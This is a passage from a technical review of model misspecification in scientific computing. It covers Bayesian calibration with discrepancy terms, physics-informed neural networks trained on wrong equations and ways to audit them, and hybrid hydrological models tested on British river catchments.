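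*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) tested whether the difficulty is computational by supplying the true discrepancy δ in simulated datasets and estimating everything else. The estimates of the calibration parameters were then stable. The quantities describing the size and smoothness of δ were still hard to estimate, because different combinations of the two can fit almost equally well.

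In *Learning about physical parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) analysed the simple machine in three ways, using observations at efforts up to 4. The analysis without a discrepancy term gave biased and overconfident results for β and for predictions inside and outside the observed range.

With a generic δ centred on zero, predictions within the range of the data were correct, and at *x* = 1.5 they improved as data accumulated. The range of plausible values for β became much wider and stopped narrowing around the wrong value, but it still excluded the true value, 0.65. At *x* = 6, outside the data, more observations didn't help. The prediction was acceptable at that point but got worse at higher efforts. Nothing is known about δ far from the data, so the prediction reverts to that of the calibrated theory.

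The third analysis added information about how the theory fails. It required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 1.5. With this realistic information, the analysis recovered the true β.

Requiring δ′(0) to be zero works because it removes the freedom that the proof relies on. The slope of the real curve at zero effort is β + δ′(0), so β must equal that slope. An engineer can justify the condition by arguing that friction is negligible at very low effort. But if the condition is false, the analysis gives the wrong β. For example, if the machine also wasted a tenth of the effort at every level, the real slope at zero would be 0.585, and the analysis would give that number instead of 0.65.

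Browning and colleagues' solution to the cell problem depends on a similar condition. They replaced the theory's rule for crowding with an unknown smooth function, but required that function to have no effect on growth when the density is near zero, which keeps the meaning of the growth rate fixed. With 200 measurements at each time point, the 95% intervals for the growth rate were 0.91 to 1.05 and 0.95 to 1.11, and both include the true value of 1.

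But the crowding function they recovered was not the real one, because it had absorbed the effects of the gap. When they tried the approach in the simpler test, with cells that started at half the maximum density, the plausible growth rates covered several orders of magnitude. That wide range was correct, because the data contained no growth at low density. Models with a fixed crowding rule gave much narrower ranges only because they assumed the shape of the curve at low density.

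### Other ways to get a unique answer

Some methods avoid the problem by changing what the parameter means. "L2 calibration" defines it as the value that brings the theory closest to reality over the observed range, measured by squared error. For the machine that is 0.565, by definition. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, keeps the discrepancy term but requires it to be orthogonal to the theory's gradient, which here means that

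$$\int x\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$$

Substituting δ = *r* − β*x* into this gives β = ∫*xr* d*x* / ∫*x*² d*x*, which is again 0.565. These definitions are sensible for getting a well-behaved fit, but not for learning how the machine works.

A common engineering shortcut has the same effect. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, fits the parameters without accounting for the discrepancy, then models the remaining gap. In the machine example, that gap would never exceed 0.09, so an engineer who took it to be the theory's error would think friction hardly mattered.

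Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, try to recover the parameter's true physical value. The modeller specifies the theory's average error over one or more chosen regions, using zero if they have no information, and this is enough to make the parameter unique. For the machine, assuming zero average error between *x* = 0 and *x* = 4 would put β at about 0.575, because friction makes the true error negative everywhere. To get the true value of 0.65, the modeller would have to know that the theory overpredicts by about 0.15 on average.

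Their results are much better than this might suggest. In one simulation the true parameter was 2.5, and with 61 observations their method's typical error was 0.01, compared with 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method and 0.80 for L2 calibration. But the theory's average error in that simulation is exactly zero, as their method assumes by default. In another simulation they deliberately supplied wrong averages, and the estimates stayed close to the true value of 2. The simulator's quadratic term is centred on exactly 2, which may have helped.

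They also tested the method on mirrors used to make computer chips, using data from a lithography company, modified for confidentiality. They fitted the models to mirrors heated to 400 degrees or less and predicted the reflectance of hotter ones. Their method's typical error was 0.011, against 0.030 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method and 0.023 for Plumlee's. A Bayesian version of L2 calibration did worst. Its parameter estimates were tightly concentrated, yet its 90% prediction intervals contained none of the measurements from the hotter mirrors.

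Li and Xiong take this as evidence that recovering the true parameters is the key to extrapolation. The test can support that only indirectly, because nobody knows the true parameters of the mirrors, and the simple machine is a counterexample. At *x* = 6 its real output is 3.00. The theory predicts 3.39 with the wrong β of 0.565 and 3.90 with the true β, so the true β gives the worse prediction. A correct parameter helps only if the modeller also knows what the missing mechanism does outside the data, and O'Hagan argues that this takes even better prior knowledge than finding the parameter does.

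### Where knowledge of the error can come from

To find out where a theory is wrong, a modeller needs to know something about how it goes wrong, and will most likely ask the expert who supplied it. That expert may still be able to help, because people often know more about a theory's failings than they can write into its equations. For example, an engineer with no formula for friction still knows that friction never adds mechanical energy to a system.

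Measuring θ separately can also help. Once θ is known, the equation in the proof gives a single δ, so the theory's error can be found from the original data. For the machine, the separate measurement could be a careful bench test at very low effort. However, O'Hagan notes that people usually calibrate a parameter because they lack good independent information about it.

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* lists another option, which is to measure several outputs or operate the system under several conditions. A thermometer on the machine's bearings would be enough. If the lost work turns into heat, the bearings will warm, and no value of β can explain that.

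Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, propose learning about the error by experimenting on the simulator, the program that computes the theory's predictions. They divide the error, or discrepancy, into an internal part that modellers can assess this way and an external part that they can't. Modellers might let a constant drift over time, give men and women different parameters, add random noise at each step, use a finer numerical grid or vary the starting conditions. They make the changes as large as they think plausible, rerun the simulator many times and record how far its output moves on average and how much it varies.

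The aim is to measure how much the theory's simplifications could matter without fitting a more complicated theory to the data. Goldstein and colleagues argue that this avoids confusing parameters with discrepancy, because modellers assess each source of uncertainty separately. This answers the identifiability proof, which assumes that the same observations have to determine both. An engineer who added a rough friction term to the machine's simulator would see that friction always lowers the output and matters least at low effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan had to supply little more than these two facts.

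Their worked example is a predator-prey model with three rates. They generated the "real" populations from a more complicated version with random births and deaths, slightly different starting numbers and rates that changed over time. They first ran the simple model with 750 combinations of rates and discarded any whose output was more than three standard deviations from the data, after allowing for measurement error and a cautious 15% for discrepancy. This left 60 combinations.

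This procedure, known as history matching, doesn't look for a best fit, so the parameters are less likely to compensate for the theory's faults. It also guards against the opposite mistake of rejecting a useful theory. MOGP Emulator's *Discussion*, part of the guidance for a software package, warns that modellers can make this mistake when they ignore discrepancy.

Goldstein and colleagues then ran 200 variations on each surviving combination, with different starting populations and rates that rose and fell over time. Uncertainty about the starting populations accounted for most of the internal discrepancy early on, while the changing rates sometimes mattered more later. The size of the error also depended on the parameters, and a single δ(*x*) cannot represent that dependence. Across the variations, an error at the first population peak tended to carry over to the second, and correcting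 for this brought the forecasts of the second peak closer to its true position.

The example was favourable in one respect, because the experiments included rates that change over time. Such rates were among the actual differences between the simple model and the "real" populations, although the experiments assumed a different pattern of change. Goldstein and colleagues allowed a nominal 2% of the model's output for everything the experiments left out. If nobody had thought of changing rates, that 2% would have had to cover them too.

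## Does a physics-informed network show when its equation is wrong?

O'Hagan's machine had a single parameter, so a modeller could at least notice when its estimate shifted. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) can have thousands of weights, none of which individually corresponds to a physical quantity. Whether a PINN can reveal a wrong equation depends mainly on whether its training included any measurements.

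### How PINN training works

Suppose a hot drink starts 60 degrees warmer than the room. The expert theory is Newton's law of cooling, *u*′ = −*ku*, where *u* is the drink's excess temperature and *k* is the cooling rate. The expert puts *k* at 2.4 per hour, but the true rate, which nobody knows, is 2.0.

The network takes a time *t* and returns a temperature *u*(*t*). Its weights start out random, so its first curve is arbitrary. The program needs the slope *u*′(*t*), which it computes by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple operations with known derivatives, so the chain rule gives the exact slope of the network's curve at any time. If the equation contains a second derivative, the program differentiates again.

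The program then picks many times at which to check the equation and calculates the equation residual, *u*′ + 2.4*u*, at each. Another term in the loss penalises the network if its curve doesn't start at 60. In problems with a spatial dimension, similar terms cover the edges of the region. If someone has taken thermometer readings *y*, a final term penalises the network for missing them:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \big(u'(t_i)+2.4\,u(t_i)\big)^2 + \big(u(0)-60\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_j \big(u(t_j)-y_j\big)^2$$

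Each term in the loss can have its own weight. Many studies lower the total first with the Adam optimiser, which takes quick, rough steps, and then with L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to take more precise ones.

Without the thermometer term, the network solves the expert's equation. It learns 60*e*^(−2.4*t*), and both remaining loss terms fall almost to zero. After half an hour it predicts that the drink is 18 degrees warmer than the room, but the real drink is 22 degrees warmer. More training can't close this gap, because nothing in the loss depends on the real drink.

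### Training on the equation alone

McShannon and Dietrich trained networks this way on standard problems and deliberately gave some of them a wrong coefficient. One problem was the lid-driven cavity, a box of fluid stirred by a sliding lid. Its coefficient is the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less.

Networks trained with Reynolds numbers 5% to 100% above the correct value of 400 produced flows that differed from the correctly specified ones by 26% to 71%. Their average training losses were 0.0071 to 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation, and the differences were within the variation between runs. These figures come from the end of the Adam phase, and incomplete training probably explains part of the difference in the flows. The 5% error changed the flow more than the 10% error did, and even the correctly specified cavity networks differed from published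 benchmark values by 10% to 63%.

Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen, allows a cleaner comparison because it has a known exact solution. Coefficient errors of 5% to 200% changed the exact solution by 0.25% to 7.3% and the networks' solutions by 0.6% to 8.0%, so the networks had roughly solved the equations in their loss functions. The average loss for each wrong coefficient was lower than the 0.011 for the correct one, although losses varied widely from run to run.

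The error sometimes shows in the loss. In the cavity at a Reynolds number of 100, and in a problem where a pulse drifts and spreads, the wrong coefficients raised the loss by a factor of up to about four. But someone with only one network has no correctly specified one to compare it with. McShannon and Dietrich tried a fixed alarm threshold of 0.01 for the cavity, and 38% of the correctly specified networks exceeded it.

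A wrong coefficient can even lower the loss. Viscosity multiplies one term in the cavity's equation residual. Training at a Reynolds number of 600 instead of 400 reduces the viscosity by a third, so the same error in that term contributes only four ninths as much after squaring. This explains only part of the lower loss, because the boundary terms, which don't contain the viscosity, made up more than 80% of the loss and were lower too. After L-BFGS, however, the wrong equation had the higher loss, at 0.00058 compared with 0.00025 for the right one.

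Comparing solutions doesn't show that the equation is wrong either. After 20,000 Adam steps on Burgers' equation, networks trained with a 50% coefficient error were closer, on average, to networks trained with the correct coefficient than those networks were to one another.

### Reading the coefficient back out of the network

McShannon and Dietrich's remedy is to work out which coefficient fits the trained network's output, rather than look at the size of the loss. They write the equation residual as *A* − *νB*, where *ν* is the coefficient, *B* is the term it multiplies and *A* is everything else. In Burgers' equation, *A* is *u*ₜ + *uu*ₓ and *B* is *u*ₓₓ, where the subscripts mark derivatives in time and space.

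The analyst freezes the network and evaluates *A* and *B* at thousands of points, which gives two long lists of numbers. The sum of squared residuals for any *ν* is then

$$\|A-\nu B\|^2 = A^\top A - 2\nu A^\top B + \nu^2 B^\top B$$

where *A*ᵀ*B* means multiplying the two lists point by point and adding up the results. Setting the derivative with respect to *ν* to zero gives the value that the network satisfies best:

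$$\hat\nu = \frac{A^\top B}{B^\top B}$$

For the drink, *A* is *u*′ and *B* is −*u*. A network that has learned 60*e*^(−2.4*t*) has *u*′ = −2.4*u* everywhere, so the formula returns exactly 2.4. In the cavity, the estimates were 149 to 152 for networks whose documented Reynolds number was 100 but which were actually trained at 150, and 99 to 103 for networks trained at 100. The calculation needs no measurements or retraining.

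A real network satisfies its equation only approximately, so the analyst also needs to know how far to trust the estimate. McShannon and Dietrich use a normalised residual:

$$\rho = \frac{\|A-\hat\nu B\|^2}{\|A\|^2}$$

This is the share of *A* (in squared terms) that no value of the coefficient can explain. Dividing by *A* removes the scale effect that distorts the raw loss. In the comparison between Reynolds numbers of 400 and 600, the average *ρ* was higher for the wrong equation at every stage of training, though early on the gap was no larger than the variation between runs.

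A small *ρ* doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Let *r* be the residual at the coefficient used in training, and *θ* the angle between *r* and *B*, with both lists treated as vectors. The part of *r* along *B* shifts the estimate, while *ρ* measures the part at right angles to *B*. In a well-trained network, the relative error of the estimate is therefore close to √*ρ* × |cot *θ*|. If *ρ* is 0.0001, the error is 1% when *θ* is 45 degrees, but only 0.1% when *θ* is 84 degrees. The analyst can calculate *ρ*, but needs to know the coefficient used in training to calculate *θ*.

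Poor training can also spoil the estimate. In the standard cavity, the moving lid meets stationary walls, so the velocity jumps at the upper corners, which a smooth network can't reproduce. When McShannon and Dietrich made the lid's velocity fall smoothly to zero at the corners, the error in the recovered coefficient fell from 11.9% to 0.085%.

To decide when a gap between the estimate and the documented coefficient is suspicious, they divided the evaluation points into 64 tiles. They drew 64 tiles at random with replacement, recalculated the estimate, and repeated this 400 times. The spread of the 400 estimates gives a standard error. The test flags a network if its estimate is more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented coefficient. They ran the test on Burgers' equation.

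| Error in the coefficient | Flagged after Adam | Flagged after L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 1% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2% | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3% | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |

These are good results for a test that takes about as much computation as calculating the loss once. The extra training did not make the test more sensitive, and it missed one network with a 2% error. McShannon and Dietrich warn against applying the detection limit to other equations without recalibrating it.

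A problem from pure mathematics showed that the test can miss errors. The Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation is a simplified model whose solutions can break down in a finite time, and mathematicians look for the rate at which this happens. Smooth solutions exist only at isolated rates, one of which is about 1.18. In these networks, the rate is a coefficient in the equation and also sets part of the architecture, including how fast the output decays far from the centre.

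When only the equation had the wrong rate, the estimate moved about 45% of the way toward the wrong rate, and *ρ* rose well above its usual range even for an error of 0.2%. When both the equation and the architecture had the wrong rate, *ρ* stayed in its usual range for errors of up to 2%, because the two agreed with each other and left no inconsistency to detect. The estimate then matched the wrong rate to within 0.11%, so only someone who already knew the right rate could have used the estimate to spot the error.

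The audit has the same limit for ordinary coefficients, because it compares a network with its documentation, not with nature. It would catch the mistake if a technician typed 4.2 instead of the expert's 2.4. But the drink actually cools at 2.0, and if the technician typed 2.4 correctly, the audit would miss the expert's error because the estimate and the documentation would both match the expert's value.

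### When measurements contradict the equation

If the equation is wrong and the loss includes thermometer readings, no curve can satisfy every term. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* defines a problem as mis-specified when its equations have no solution once combined with real data. The weights in the loss determine where the conflict between the equations and the data shows up.

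If the readings are plentiful and heavily weighted, the network learns something close to the true curve, 60*e*^(−2*t*). The equation residual is then 0.4*u*, which starts at 24 degrees per hour and shrinks as the drink cools. A plot of this residual against *u* has a slope of 0.4, which is the expert's error, and the audit formula returns 2.0. If the equation is heavily weighted instead, the curve stays near the expert's, and the thermometer readings are up to 4 degrees above it. With intermediate weights, the error shows up partly in the equation residuals and partly in the data residuals, and each part may be small enough to be mistaken for noise. A modeller who wants to find the error should therefore plot the two sets of residuals separately, since the total loss combines them.

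Many modellers also let training choose the coefficient, which removes most of the visible conflict. Fock did this for the sensor that picks up several diffusion rates. With noise-free data, the wrong equation raised the PINN's prediction error only to 0.0005, an excellent fit, but the estimated diffusion rate was 30% off. In tests with 7% measurement noise, the prediction error was smaller than the noise. The problem showed in the estimated rate, which changed by 27% across successive quarters of the observation period. Fock also found that a network whose training stopped too early can look like one with a wrong equation, so it makes sense to check convergence before concluding that the expert's equation is wrong.

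### Nine guesses at a lathe

Zhao, Ding and colleagues, in *Physics Informed Machine Learning with Misspecified Priors* (2022), made an early attempt to study fallible experts directly. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and vibration can spoil the cut. Engineers often describe the vibration with the equation

$$a\,y'' + b\,y' + c\,y + d = 0$$

where *a* acts as mass, *b* as damping, *c* as stiffness and *d* as a constant force. Zhao and colleagues recruited one researcher, six technicians or engineers and two students through freelancing websites and asked each for the four numbers. They then compared the resulting curves with a tenth of a second of sensor data from a real lathe.

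The mean squared errors, on a normalised scale, ranged from 0.079 to 0.89. They were a poor guide to who understood the vibration. The natural frequency depends on *c*/*a*, and eight of the nine answers imply roughly 90 to 130 cycles per second. The remaining answer implies about 500, yet it had the third-lowest error. The errors mostly follow *d*/*c*, which sets the resting position around which the tool vibrates. Seven of the nine participants also set the damping to zero, which would let the vibration go on forever.

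Zhao and colleagues then trained PINNs with one participant's equation on half of the 16,000 data points and tested them on the rest. They put the adjustable weight on the data, so a larger weight here gives the equation less influence. Raising the weight from 1 to 10¹², which leaves the equation almost no influence, lowered the error on the held-out data from 0.0064 to 0.0043, the lowest of the twelve settings they tried. It also raised the mean squared equation residual from 0.0004 to 17.5.

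They still preferred the more strongly anchored network, because its curve was smoother and because they took the other network's large equation residual as a sign of overfitting (fitting noise as if it were signal). But the equation was one person's guess, and the study's premise was that such guesses can be wrong, so departing from it is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

They may still have been right about the overfitting. The held-out points were scattered among the training points, only microseconds away. If the noise changes slowly, a network that fits the noise at one point will also do well at neighbouring points, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. The results were also erratic. A weight of 10⁹ gave an error of 0.019, more than four times the error at 10¹², although the equation had hardly any influence at either weight.

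A second recording at the same settings would help to separate overfitting from discovery, because a force missing from the equation should have the same effect again, while random noise won't repeat. Holding out whole stretches of time instead of scattered points would make the existing test harder to pass by fitting noise. An analyst could also plot the equation residual against the tool's position and speed, or against the angle of the spinning metal, because a missing force will often depend on one of these. The existing recording is too short for the angle plot, because at the 570 revolutions per minute given on its label, it covers slightly less than one turn.

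### Does the wrong physics wash out?

Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem showing that if the weight on the expert's equation is proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of measurements, the contribution of the equation's error to their bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. With averaged losses, this amounts to keeping the equation's total weight fixed as measurements are added.

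The proof is weaker than this summary suggests. It assumes that for every *m* some network has a training loss of exactly zero, so it matches every measurement and satisfies the wrong equation at every point where the program checks it. The loss in the bound also weights the true equation's residual by 1/*m*. That weighted term would shrink as *m* grows even if the residual stayed large, so the bound doesn't show that the network comes to obey the true equation. The lathe experiment doesn't test the rate, because it used 8,000 training points throughout.

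*On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) shows why a training loss near zero proves little. In one example, the equation forces *u* to stay constant along diagonal lines in space and time, and the boundary conditions set *u* to 1. Even if the real system doesn't behave this way, a large enough network can match the data by outputting 1 everywhere except on a very narrow ridge along the diagonal through each measurement. This output satisfies the equation and breaks the boundary conditions only where the ridges meet the boundary. As the ridges narrow, the total loss tends to zero and the network's output tends to 1 almost everywhere, whatever the true function is.

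In this example the modeller can't see the conflict in any term of the loss. Doumèche and colleagues solve this by adding a penalty on the network's weights and another on the size of its output and derivatives, so that narrow ridges increase the loss.

They prove that, with these penalties, the expected squared error for linear equations falls at least as fast as log²(*n*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. This holds even when the equation is wrong, but the constant in front of the rate grows with the equation's error. The theory's weight relative to the data has to fall as log(*n*)/√*n*. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 therefore divides the weight by 5, while Zhao and colleagues' rule would divide it by 100. The proof applies in the limit of very large networks and unlimited checking points, and it guarantees accuracy only where there are observations.

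They also prove that, in the limit and on average, the network violates the supplied equations no more than the real system does. The violation they measure includes the boundary conditions. A modeller should therefore treat the trained network's violation as a low estimate of how badly the theory fails.

Their simulation used a theory with the solution *e*^(*t*−*x*), while the true function also had a small ripple, 0.1 cos(2π*x*). The ripple changes the solution by only 0.005 in mean square. But the equation contains a derivative, and differentiating a wave this short multiplies its mean square by about 40. The equation residual of the true function is therefore about 0.2. An error that is hard to see in the predictions can be obvious in the equation residual if the network has learned the true function well enough.

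The observations came from only half of the region. With 17 observations, the network was already more accurate than the theory in that half. With 1,000, it reproduced the ripple there but still largely followed the wrong equation in the other half.

### Adding a second network for the error

Zou, Meng and Karniadakis (2023) proposed correcting the equation during training. They add another neural network to represent whatever the equation leaves out. For the drink, the equation becomes

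$$u' + 2.4\,u = s(t)$$

where *s* is the output of the second network. Both networks train together on the same loss, with the equation residual now equal to *u*′ + 2.4*u* − *s*. If the first network learns the true curve, the second should learn *s* = 0.4*u*.

The correction removes the conflict between equation and data, because for any curve *u* some *s* makes the equation residual zero. That conflict had been a sign that the equation was wrong. The evidence against the expert's equation is now in *s*, and a modeller who checks only the loss and the predictions won't see it.

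Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, built a version in which the solution and the correction share an internal representation, so that the method can estimate the uncertainty of both. They tested it on a simulated quantity that grows by itself and also receives an outside supply *f*(*t*):

$$u' = f(t) + 1.5\,u(1-u)$$

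The wrong theory replaced the growth term with a coefficient times cos(*u*). They supplied 80 noise-free measurements of *u* and *f*.

| Equation used in training | Coefficient | Error in *u* | Error in the growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5004 (fitted) | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| Wrong | 0.237 (fitted) | 3.2% | 41.8% |
| Wrong, with correction | 0.2 (fixed) | 0.34% | 2.7% |

The wrong theory gave a solution that was only 3.2% off, although its growth term was off by 42%. The correction repaired most of both errors. The 2.7% refers to the whole growth term, which is 0.2 cos(*u*) plus the output of the correction network. If the coefficient had been fixed at 0.3, the network would have had to learn a different correction to reach the same total, so the correction has meaning only relative to a fixed theory. If the coefficient were free as well, the data could not separate it from the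 correction, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's calibration method.

The measurements of *f* are just as important, because the growth term equals *u*′ − *f* and dense measurements of *u* and *f* therefore determine it. Without measurements of the supply, *f*, the correction could have absorbed errors in *f* as easily as errors in the growth law. Calculating *u*′ also amplifies noise. With 40 noisy measurements, the error was 1.6% in *u* but rose to 7.2% in the growth term. A Bayesian PINN with a similar correction network had a smaller error in *u* (1.1%) but a larger one in the growth term (11.1%). A modeller who chose between the two methods by their predictions of *u* would have picked the one that described the missing mechanism less well.

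Another problem with a correction that depends only on time or position is that it describes the theory's error on just one occasion. For a drink that starts 60 degrees above room temperature, *s*(*t*) is 24*e*^(−2*t*). For one that starts at 30 degrees above, it should be half that, so a correction learned from the first drink would be twice as large as it should be for the second. Writing the correction as 0.4*u* avoids this problem, because that law carries over to other drinks.

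In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the correction depend on the problem's input and the predicted solution. They use operator networks, which learn to turn any starting state into a full solution, so they can handle new cases without retraining. In one test, they trained on 2,000 simulated solutions of Burgers' equation but left the term that makes waves steepen out of the assumed equation.

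On new cases, the network with the wrong equation had an error of 7.98%, compared with 2.07% for an unanchored model, so the expert theory made the error almost four times as large. With the correction, the error fell to 1.01%, close to the 0.79% for the correct equation. This suggests that a partly wrong theory can still improve predictions if the model can depart from it.

The recovered correction was much less accurate than the solution. It differed from the missing term by 23%, and in two other tests with faulty versions of Burgers' equation it was off by 25% and 19%. Ma and colleagues could measure these errors only because they had removed or added the terms themselves. With a real system, a modeller could fix the theory's coefficients and train the correction several times, from different random starts and on different subsets of the data. If the corrections disagree, none of them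 is a reliable description of the missing physics. If they agree, the modeller can test the correction on a case not used in training, such as a drink that starts at a different temperature.

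## If a learned part repairs the theory, can anyone see the repair?

Ma and colleagues' network predicted well even though its correction was inaccurate. Hybrid models carry the same risk by design, because the learned part can compensate for the theory's faults and people usually judge the combination by how well it predicts. If it predicts well, they tend to give the theory some of the credit.

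### Two ways to repair a theory

The simplest hybrid adds a learned correction to the theory's prediction:

prediction = f(x) + g(x)

Here f is the theory and g is a neural network. Like Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term, g can make up the difference between any theory and the real system's behaviour, r(x). Even if f always predicted zero river flow, the two together would still match r(x), because g would learn the whole flow.

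The accuracy of such a model depends on how easy r − f is to learn, which is not the same as how close f is to the truth. Suppose one flood theory always predicts 30% too much water, while another predicts the right amounts but puts every flood a day late. The network can learn the 30% error easily. The late floods leave a large shortfall one day and a large excess the next, so the network has to learn the timing of every storm to correct them.

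The other main design lets a network set the theory's parameters, often with new values at every time step. For example, a theory might model a river's flow with a single bucket that releases *s/k* each day, where *s* is the water in the bucket and *k* is the recession parameter. If the bucket holds 50 mm, *k* = 10 exactly reproduces a flow of 5 mm, and *k* = 100 exactly reproduces a flow of 0.5 mm. If *k* can be anything from 1 to 500, the network can match any daily flow from a five-hundredth of the bucket's water to all of it.

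A single bucket can therefore reproduce almost any flow record, as long as the total water adds up. The network still has to predict the right *k* from the weather, but that is not much harder than predicting the flow from the weather, which LSTMs do well. The changing *k* acts as a correction, as g does, but isn't labelled as one in the model. Feng and colleagues, who built the HBV hybrid, warned that a model with such changing parameters might behave more like a type of LSTM than a description of a catchment.

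### Three theories of British rivers

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested that concern on 669 British catchments by keeping the network the same and changing the theory. Their plausible theory was the bucket model with five stores. They also tried a single bucket with two adjustable numbers, *k* and a multiplier for evaporation. A third, deliberately nonsensical model sent all rain and meltwater first into the store meant for slow groundwater, then into a store for faster underground flow, and finally into the soil, which fed the river.

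They scored each model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency on eleven years that they had kept out of training:

$$\text{NSE} = 1-\frac{\sum(\text{observed}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{observed}-\text{average observed})^2}$$

A score of 0.84 means the model's squared errors add up to 16% of those from predicting the average flow every day. The table gives the median scores and a soil moisture check on the hybrids.

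| Theory | NSE with constant parameters | NSE with the network | Soil moisture correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | – |

With constant parameters, the theories score in the order a hydrologist would rank them, but with the network, the single bucket scores higher than the plausible model. The nonsense hybrid also scored higher in 60% of catchments than the plausible theory did with constant parameters. Someone who saw only that hybrid's median score of 0.80 could easily conclude that rain passes through the groundwater before it reaches the soil.

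The hybrid with the nonsense model did score 0.07 lower than the LSTM alone. Training pushed the nonsense model's recession parameters to the lowest values that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues allowed, which would make the misplaced stores drain as fast as possible. Wider limits might therefore have closed part of the gap.

None of the theories includes dams or water withdrawals, so the network might only have been making up for those. To check, the team repeated the comparison on 60 catchments that had little human influence and were large enough for daily data to capture changes in flow. The hybrids scored 0.87, 0.88 and 0.82, in the order of the table, and the plausible theory alone still scored 0.76.

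The network couldn't override conservation of water. The hybrid with the plausible theory scored below zero in 44 catchments, compared with three for the LSTM alone, probably because of biased rainfall data. The hybrid therefore kept one part of the theory, but all three theories share that part, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

### What the soil moisture check can show

Modellers often defend hybrids by pointing to quantities they weren't trained on, but getting these right doesn't necessarily show that a model's internal workings are realistic. For example, a model trained only on river flow might also get soil moisture right. The plausible hybrid's soil store had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, a gridded reconstruction of land conditions, and the nonsense hybrid's had a median correlation of 0.85.

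Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties in dry weather will follow the right pattern. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a store that always held a tenth of the correct amount of water would score as well as a perfect one. ERA5-Land's soil moisture is itself a simulation, so the check compares one model with another.

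The plausible theory with constant parameters also scored 0.86. Adding the network raised its median flow score from 0.76 to 0.84 but left the median agreement on soil moisture unchanged. By this measure, the network didn't make the soil store more realistic.

Researchers can get soil moisture out of a network without a bucket model. An earlier team trained a small extra model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from the memory of an ordinary LSTM. The probe's median correlation was 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil moisture data for training, but Acuña Espinoza and colleagues note that a simple probe may need few examples.

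The parameters themselves are more informative. In the plausible theory, the share of incoming water that passes straight through the soil is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *s* is the water in the soil, *s*_max is the soil's capacity and β controls the shape of the relationship. With *s* = 50 mm, *s*_max = 100 mm and β = 2, a quarter of the water passes through. If the network lowers *s*_max to 60 mm, the share rises to 69%. In one catchment, both parameters rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones. That gives the right flow, but it is hard to see why a catchment's soil would have a smaller capacity in winter.

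In another catchment, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly. The network had raised the score there from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the improvement in the catchment with the seasonal pattern. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a perfect theory would need only constant parameters, so this movement is a sign of what the theory lacks. Two catchments can't establish a general rule, but anyone with a hybrid of this kind can make the same plot.

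### Measuring how hard the network works

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues turned this idea into a number. They measure how widely a network's internal values range over time, using entropy:

$$H = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$$

Here *p* is the distribution of the values. If a value spreads evenly over an interval of width *w*, its entropy is log *w*. A width of 1 gives zero, and a width of 0.1 gives −2.3, so lower numbers mean less movement. For many values at once, the method estimates the entropy from the distance between each day's set of values and its nearest neighbours.

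Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers from which it calculates its output, because measuring the entropy of the theory's parameters gives misleading comparisons. Suppose a theory gains a useless parameter that the network holds within an interval of width 0.001. If that parameter varies independently of the others, it lowers the total entropy by 6.9, and the network seems to be doing less work. Every network in the study has the same number of hidden states, and an LSTM without a theory is the reference. If a hybrid's entropy is lower than the reference, the theory made the task easier, and if it's higher, the theory made it harder.

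They first tried this on simulated rivers with a known law, in which a store releases *s*^1.2/24 each day. When they gave the network the correct law, it held the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. They also gave it a theory with a linear store that releases *s/k* until it overflows. Below the overflow level, that theory can match the real flow only if

$$k = 24\,s^{-0.2}$$

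This means that *k* has to be about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.5 when it holds 100 mm. In the experiment, *k* did rise at low flows and fall at high ones. All the hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the right theory from the wrong ones. But the five theories that contained the true law in some form had lower entropy than the LSTM alone, and the three that didn't had higher entropy.

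For the real rivers, they retrained the British models with 64 hidden states each. The LSTM on its own had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments. Its median was −151, compared with −128 for the nonsense hybrid, −113 for the plausible one and −111 for the single bucket. Stretching the range of every hidden state by a factor of about 1.8 would raise entropy by as much as the gap between the LSTM and the plausible hybrid.

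The design of the hybrids suggests why. An LSTM without a theory turns its hidden states into a flow with one weighted sum. In a hybrid, the network sets all the parameters before the bucket model runs, so it never receives the amount of water in the stores as an input. This doesn't matter if the theory is right, because constant parameters will do. But if the theory is wrong, the network has to set *k* = *s/Q* to get a flow of *Q* from a store holding *s*, so it must track the water in the store itself as well as predict the river's flow.

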